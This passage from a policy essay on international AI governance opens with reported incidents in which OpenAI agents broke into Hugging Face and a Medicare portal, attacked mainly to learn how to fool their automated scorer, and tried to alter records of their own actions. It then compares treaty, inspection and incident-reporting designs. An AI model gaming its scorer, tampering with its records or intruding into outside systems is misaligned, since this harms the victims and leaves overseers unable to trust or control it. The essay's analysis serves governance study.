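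Investigators also changed their explanation of why the agents attacked. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research later examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. In August, they concluded that the agents could already produce answers and had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Some agents had also tried to alter the records of their own actions. Even with the developer's help and the agents' written reasoning, investigators took about six weeks to reach this explanation.

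Experts disagreed about how far the humans were responsible. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who objected that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system had followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University thought the AI system had carried out the attack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". OpenAI itself concluded, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, that alignment had failed as much as security. These views conflict less than they seem to, because people had told the agents to practice attacks and had switched off their safeguards, but none of the published findings indicate that anyone chose Hugging Face as a target.

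### The Medicare portal

After the July attack, OpenAI searched the records of its earlier training and testing and found a case in Australia. On June 19, Australian time, an internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament.

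| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | July 11–13, at the attack's peak | June 19 |
| OpenAI knows | July 20 | By August 12 |
| Victim learns that OpenAI's agents did it | By July 21 | September 11, from an email sent the day before |
| Public learns that OpenAI's agents did it | July 21 | September 24 |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15, rated the impact low and took the portal offline that evening. On September 18, the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publicize the breach without mutual agreement. The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach only on September 19.

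Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he criticizes the company's delay and promises to examine why the government's own systems did not detect the intrusion. His government set up a task force and a forensic investigation, and began considering whether the breach broke the law and whether to make companies report such incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor".

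Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and so had contacted technicians instead of ministers. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. For almost three months, the Australian government did not know that a company based in a friendly country had intruded into its computers.

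### From an act to an aim

Both victims had good reasons to accept that no one had ordered the intrusion. Hugging Face and OpenAI are American companies, Australia is an ally of the United States, and OpenAI came forward itself. Suppose instead that an agent from a Chinese laboratory had broken into an American government portal during a dispute over Taiwan. American analysts might find that the agent had no safeguards and that its developer had set it to practice attacking computers. The laboratory could be telling the truth if it replied that a test had gone wrong, but a government that had ordered the intrusion could give the same explanation.

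If AI systems did only what people told them to do, an intrusion would be strong evidence that someone had ordered it. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival state orders five intrusions a year, and its developers' AI agents cause another 95 by accident when they exceed their instructions. Only one in twenty of the intrusions the victim sees is then deliberate. A victim that doesn't know how often agents behave this way can't tell whether the rival ordered all 100 or only five. Its uncertainty about the technology therefore makes it uncertain about what the rival did, and so about what the rival intends.

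A victim that underestimates how often accidents happen may retaliate against a state for an accident. If it overestimates their frequency, it may excuse deliberate attacks, which a hostile state can then pass off as accidents.

In the rational design scheme, uncertainty about behavior means that a state does not know what others have done. In these incidents, OpenAI did not know what its own agents had done, so even a sincere assurance from Washington in July that no American company had entered the Medicare portal would have been wrong.

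An agent's choices can hint at what is behind an attack. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, noticed that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for anything a human attacker could sell, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. That suggests the attacker was not an ordinary criminal, but it does not rule out a state, since an intelligence service might want the same data.

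The instructions that people gave the agents would be better evidence of intent. Forlini points out that OpenAI's August account of the attack left out the exact prompt. Even if the developer published it, a distrustful rival might doubt it, since outsiders could not easily confirm that it was genuine and complete.

Hugging Face ran into a small version of the same problem when it investigated the attack. It asked American AI models to help with the analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. The company used a Chinese model instead.

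Neither incident led a government to mistake an accident for an attack by another state, so the danger of such a mistake remains an inference from how little the victims knew. Dividing incidents into accidents and hostile acts is also too simple, because a government that lets its companies test attack tools without secure containment accepts a risk to other countries, even if it does not want any particular intrusion. If such accidents continued after repeated complaints, the victims would learn something about how much that government cared about their safety, even if no one had ordered an attack.

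### What shared incident reports could settle

Prompt reports would help most with identifying the source of an intrusion. In both cases, OpenAI had the records that linked the intrusion to its agents. It has since promised to notify victims before it fully understands an incident, and it told the government of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide by early October. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable Australian case. If governments shared such counts, they would know better how common accidents are, which they need to know to judge the next intrusion.

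The reports could also improve knowledge of the technology. OpenAI found that its agents misbehaved most when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time to work on it. Other developers can use this finding whether or not their governments trust each other.

Reports are much weaker evidence of intent, because a state that ordered an attack can keep quiet or report it as an accident. Silence could still arouse suspicion if honest developers usually reported, but they can do so only if they notice what their systems have done. In the example of 100 intrusions, the hostile state might report one of its five deliberate attacks as an accident and hide the other four.

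| Accidents that developers notice and report | Incidents reported | Incidents not reported | Share of unreported incidents that are deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76 accidents, 1 attack | 19 accidents, 4 attacks | 17% |
| 20% | 19 accidents, 1 attack | 76 accidents, 4 attacks | 5% |

Of all the intrusions, 5% were deliberate. When developers notice and report most accidents, an unreported intrusion is more than three times as likely to be deliberate as one picked at random, though it is still probably an accident. When they report only a fifth of accidents, an unreported intrusion is barely more likely to be deliberate than any other. Better monitoring inside companies would therefore make reports between governments more informative. It is also expensive. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said that its review was costing more than $500,000 a day.

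A detailed incident report can expose the victim's weaknesses and the developer's methods. Vaynman and Volpe raise the same objection to inspections. Governments could instead share only basic facts, such as the time of an incident, the organization responsible and whether the activity had stopped. That might be enough to call off the search for an unknown attacker, but it would not convince a suspicious government that no one had ordered the activity. Armed forces would probably keep their systems out of any such exchange.

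Reports also take time to reach the people who decide how to respond. The Medicare warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office from within the same government. A hotline between two capitals would add another step, since a company would first have to tell its own government. The attack on Hugging Face peaked over three days, and OpenAI took another week to discover that its agents were responsible. A government under a similar attack might have to decide whether to retaliate before anyone, including the developer, could tell it what had happened.

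## Existing and proposed AI arrangements: which unknown each is designed to reduce

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is one of many arrangements that governments have created or researchers have proposed for AI. Their rules on membership, tasks and revision are imperfect evidence of what the designers expected to go wrong. A body may admit every state only because the United Nations usually does, and most of the treaty proposals come from researchers who already worried about losing control of AI.

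### Bodies that pool scientific knowledge

The International AI Safety Report surveys the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the interim edition of May 2024 as a joint effort by 30 countries, including the United States and China, with the European Union and the UN. The British government led the work, and the full edition followed in January 2025. The UN created a scientific panel on AI later in 2025. The advisory body that proposed the panel wanted it to report annually on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties.

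Neither arrangement commits governments to any limits, and each can correct its findings in its next report. The theory predicts that states will pool information this way when they are mainly unsure about the state of the world. Broad participation adds little risk, because a government with hostile aims could read most of the same research anyway.

Surveys of published research do much less to reduce governments' uncertainty about what developers know. They could easily miss unreleased models like the ones METR learned about at Anthropic. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that political pressure could distort such surveys, as governments try to use them to advance their own interests.

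### A values test and an open door

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes that test AI models, began in 2024. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. In a pilot exercise, they tested models with software that members Britain and Singapore had developed. Guey and colleagues classify the network as open only to states with shared values and rate its membership as the narrowest of the fifteen arrangements they coded. China was not a founding member.

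A values test restricts membership but is a poor way to screen states for their aims, because a democracy gives up nothing by declaring that it is one. Democratic values are also a weak guide to the aims that matter most for frontier AI. The United States, for example, easily passes such a test, although its AI strategy calls for global dominance. The test does bring together governments that already trust one another in other matters, which makes it easier for them to examine sensitive systems. The network can therefore use selective membership to learn about the technology.

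China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would be open to any sovereign state, with no values test. Premier Li Qiang announced it in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai, and Guey and colleagues still regarded it as a proposal when they coded its design in June 2026. The organization would widen access to AI and help poorer countries build their own capacity. It scored one on a five-point scale of formal structure, such as a charter, a budget and voting rules, and nobody had yet specified who would fund it or make its decisions.

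WAICO responds mainly to a dispute over who benefits from AI, so its purpose fits none of the three uncertainties well. The theory predicts that such disputes lead to broader membership. WAICO might still help governments understand the technology if it trained their experts to test models.

Guey and colleagues also found that the bodies with values tests are the ones that concentrate on rights and safety. This is awkward, because a safety body that leaves out a leading developer of frontier AI does not cover one of the main sources of the risk it is meant to reduce.

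### A ban that takes distrust for granted

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a far more demanding agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization, and believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction. Their draft would prohibit anyone from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the proposed maximum.

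The United States and China would form an executive council in which each had a veto. A technical body would coordinate inspections and track AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the equipment in a monitored facility.

The draft seeks worldwide membership because excluding a state would leave it free to build the dangerous system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, another country might overtake them both in a couple of years.

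The proposal assumes that each government will suspect the other of hiding chips, and it does not take either's good intentions for granted. Both would therefore run their own intelligence efforts alongside the technical body's work. The draft's definitions go further by stating that unauthorized development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors would have to establish only what a developer had done, which is much easier than proving what it wanted.

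The agreement can therefore mainly reduce uncertainty about behavior. It deals with uncertainty about the technology mainly by setting limits low enough to leave a wide margin, because nobody knows how much training computation would produce a dangerous system. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds a year, so a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today might take 10²⁴ in about two years. To keep the limits effective, the draft also bans research that would advance frontier AI or make violations harder to detect.

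The plan still allows for some learning. The technical body could test permitted models to judge whether the limits should change. In an emergency, its director-general could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. This combines flexibility with a veto, as the theory predicts under uncertainty about the state of the world.

Scher and colleagues accept that no such agreement is politically possible yet. They think the American and Chinese governments are not worried enough about superintelligence and would act if they understood the danger. They therefore see leaders' beliefs about the technology as the main obstacle, although they design the treaty around distrust between states.

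### A treaty that waits for test results

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less restrictive, "conditional" treaty. A developer could train a model above a computing threshold as long as public safety institutes were satisfied with the results of their tests. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the developer's government would have to ensure that the developer paused. The institutes would also set and revise the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

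Here, what states must do depends on knowledge about the technology, which the institutes might not be able to supply. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's institute does not consider its tests good enough to certify a system as safe. They also cite a warning from the researcher Righetti that a low score on a test is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same high score justified a pause.

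Existing proposals also differ on where oversight should begin. Scholefield and colleagues found suggested thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The range partly reflects the different duties that would apply above each threshold, but it also shows how poorly anyone can locate the point where danger begins. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, uncertainty about that point caused cooperation to collapse.

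Distrust between states becomes a problem again when they have to act on test results. The most revealing tests require access to a model's inner workings, and an institute may get that access only for models from its own country. Each government would then have to rely on the other's results. If a Chinese institute cleared a Chinese model, American officials would need to trust the institute's honesty as well as its methods. The treaty can reduce uncertainty about AI only among governments that have some way to check each other's testing.

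### How a limit would end

States that expect large benefits from AI may refuse to sign a limit unless they know how it would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance on this in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of these treaties specifies what must be achieved before the whole treaty ends. Most of their provisions on ending concern a single state that wants to leave early.

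Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to limit training computation, and considers what conditions should allow them to relax the limit. A good condition would track the real risk, be easy to check, respect states' sovereignty and have worked before. No condition considered meets all four criteria. A fixed date is easy to check but gives no information about safety. A long period without AI accidents is weak evidence that more powerful systems would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an accident.

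Technical tests have a similar problem. Finke describes a 2025 test by Zou and colleagues in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded in all ten test cases. When anyone could try, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits because of the first result would have done so too soon.

Finke would postpone the question by applying the limit for five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. Under the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, states likewise committed to research before they knew which measures they needed. Unlike the convention, Finke's proposal would impose restrictions from the start, because AI develops much faster than ozone damage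 did.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Conditions for relaxing the limits | Possibilities include a long record of success in alignment research and a monitored global AI project | A new organization proposes them during the first five years |
| Notice before a state leaves | 12 months | 4 months |
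| What a departing state must do | Give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Cite extraordinary events |

The notice periods differ because the two proposals guard against different risks. Finke considers an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to match the members. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members with four months' notice could respond in time. Scher and colleagues worry more about the departing state, and want a year's notice to make sure it cannot build dangerous systems after it leaves.

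Their terms set a condition for leaving that works like a condition for joining. A state that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would have to surrender the chips it needed, so leaving would make sense only for a state with other reasons. Enforcing this condition would be difficult. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Nonproliferation Treaty, and other countries would have even less power over the United States or China.

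Finke's proposal is more flexible, but a government that wanted to resume the race could easily escape the limit. Extending it requires agreement, so that government could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. If unanimity seems unlikely, Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members decide. Members would then have to judge in advance which governments they trusted with that decision, so governments' aims would matter even in an agreement meant mainly to learn about AI.

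### A cartel that includes rivals

Vaynman and Volpe's proposed cartel of leading states and companies has the narrower task of making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. According to the editors' summary in Kreps and colleagues' volume, members would agree on common standards, such as watermarks that others could verify, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to comply: governments might pay more for approved systems, companies outside the cartel could lose access to profitable markets, and states could help cover the cost of meeting the standards.

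This arrangement would reduce uncertainty about behavior by helping each state see which of its rivals' systems were military. Its members could presumably revise the standards as the technology changed, and a small group would do this faster than the parties to a universal treaty.

The cartel would choose members for their power over the technology. Members would not need good motives, since even hostile states can want to avoid mistaking a civilian system for a weapon. Restrictive membership is therefore weak evidence that an agreement's designers are worried about intentions, because they may only want the few states and companies whose participation makes a difference.

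### The eight designs compared

The table gives each design's membership rule, its way of changing and the uncertainty it is best able to reduce.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | How it can change | Main uncertainty it can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | About 30 countries, including the US and China | New editions | State of the world |
| UN scientific panel | Open to all UN members' participation | Annual reports | State of the world |
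| Network of safety institutes | States with shared values | New joint tests | State of the world |
| WAICO | Any sovereign state | Unspecified when Guey and colleagues coded it | None directly; it addresses unequal access |
| Ban on superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | All states, led by the US and China | Emergency changes, council amendments, three-yearly reviews | Behavior |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Must include the US and China | Institutes revise the threshold | State of the world |
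| Five-year limit (Finke) | NATO members and China, with pressure on others to join | Conditions for relaxing it come later | State of the world |
| Cartel (Vaynman and Volpe) | Leading states and companies | Members revise their standards | Behavior |

Of the eight arrangements, only the network of institutes bases admission on what kind of state the applicant is, and none requires states to show good intentions by making a sacrifice. At first sight, this supports the claim that screening addresses the wrong problem.

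However, the designers might have avoided screening because a treaty on frontier AI achieves little without the United States and China, and either country might fail an entry test. Scher and colleagues clearly do not think the two governments trust each other. The absence of screening shows that these designers found it impractical or unhelpful, not that they considered intentions unimportant.

The proposals for limits also work only if governments already want limits. Scher and colleagues' proposal depends on leaders fearing superintelligence, and Finke assumes that the signatories consider AI about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s.

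### One treaty or several

*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), an essay in a law journal at the University of California, Davis, applies rational design to AI. It compares AI with earlier technologies to identify which cooperation and coordination problems states face. States have a coordination problem when they mainly need to settle on the same rule, such as a common format for reporting incidents, and a cooperation problem when each is tempted to break a rule that benefits them all, such as a limit on training.

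The essay recommends separate international regimes for separate problems. Its example is armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Negotiators with a narrow subject have fewer issues to bargain over and can borrow methods that have worked for similar problems.

This advice fits the theory well, because different AI problems involve different mixes of uncertainty. Governments that want to understand how models behave can pool research with almost anyone. A rule on autonomous weapons requires them to check what rival armies are doing, while a plan to share advanced models requires some confidence in what the recipients will do with them. A single treaty covering all three would need open membership for one purpose and selective membership for another.

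Some problems would still be hard to address in separate treaties. Vaynman and Volpe's analysis suggests that autonomous weapons are a hard subject to start with, because an inspector may be unable to tell a civilian drone from a military one. A general-purpose model also spans several subjects, since the same system might write software, help design a weapon and escape its developer's control. Negotiators on each subject could leave the underlying model for someone else to address.

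### What rivals could safely study together

Even a government that only wants to learn about AI has to consider its research partners' intentions. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint safety research can make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage.

Safety and capability are hard to separate. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a common technique, makes it both better behaved and more useful. Researchers who test dangerous abilities also look for ways to draw out a model's best performance. They found, for example, that models solved many problems better when told to think step by step, and developers then used this to improve their products.

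The dangers vary with the subject, as the following table shows.

| Area of research | Example | A danger of sharing it | Judgment of Bucknall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing a training run used | A partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Easier to share |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A state bends the standard to its own advantage | Easier to share |
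| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to develop harmful systems | Harder to share |
| Evaluations | Testing a model's ability to attack computer networks | The tests reveal a country's weak points | Harder to share |

Bucknall and colleagues did not measure how much each kind of cooperation would achieve, and they do not advise governments to avoid the harder areas. As precautions, they suggest that partners publish the code for a verification method and pay outsiders to find flaws in it, which would make a hidden weakness more likely to come to light.

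Some safety knowledge is worth sharing even with an enemy. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. The design was simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons, and an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans whatever Soviet leaders intended. An equivalent for AI might be a method that reliably stops a model from copying itself without permission.

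The objection is much stronger for evaluations of dangerous abilities. These tests could show governments how close a model is to causing a catastrophe, but they are also among the riskiest to share with a rival. Joint research may therefore be easiest where it reveals least about how close that catastrophe is. Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure testing environments that keep the test data private, which could reduce this conflict if they prove reliable.

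Partners' aims therefore matter for some kinds of knowledge, but mainly when governments decide who receives a particular test or tool, as with deliberate misuse. Two governments could agree on incident reports and verification methods while each kept its most sensitive cyber tests to itself or shared them only with allies.

### What accepting an inspection reveals

Koremenos and colleagues noted in 2001 that a state gives evidence of its aims by accepting inspectors, so a single inspection provision can address uncertainty about both its behavior and its preferences.

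Better inspections catch more violations, and they also make a state's acceptance of inspections stronger evidence that it is honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that membership is worth 10 to any state and that each member loses 3 through disruption from inspections. A state with a secret AI project would lose a further 20 if inspectors found it. If they had a 50% chance of finding it, that state's total expected loss would be 13, more than membership is worth, so it would stay out while an honest state would join. If they had only a 20% chance, the expected loss would fall to 7 and both would join. Acceptance separates honest states from dishonest ones only when the chance exceeds 35%.

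An honest state may also stay out, as the cheat would, if inspectors would expose military or commercial secrets worth 8 to it, bringing its total loss to 11. Vaynman and Volpe identified this difficulty in AI. The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues cite, is a possible model for a remedy. Its members could fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors whose images were no sharper than an agreed limit. Similarly, an AI inspection could measure how much computing a data center used without revealing the model or its training data.

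The details of an inspection clause can weaken what accepting it signals about a state's intentions. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the executive council must approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block one on its own territory. A smaller country would reveal more by accepting the clause, because it could not stop an inspection that the two powers had approved. Routine monitoring of declared chips would be a better test of the two powers' intentions, since it would give inspectors continuing access to the equipment.

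Continuing access also keeps the evidence up to date, which an entry test cannot do. A new leader who changed course would have to obstruct the inspectors, deceive them or leave the agreement, and the other members might notice in time to respond. But they would learn only about aims that inspections could interfere with. For example, a state could open every large data center to inspectors and still intend to use its existing models against a neighbor.
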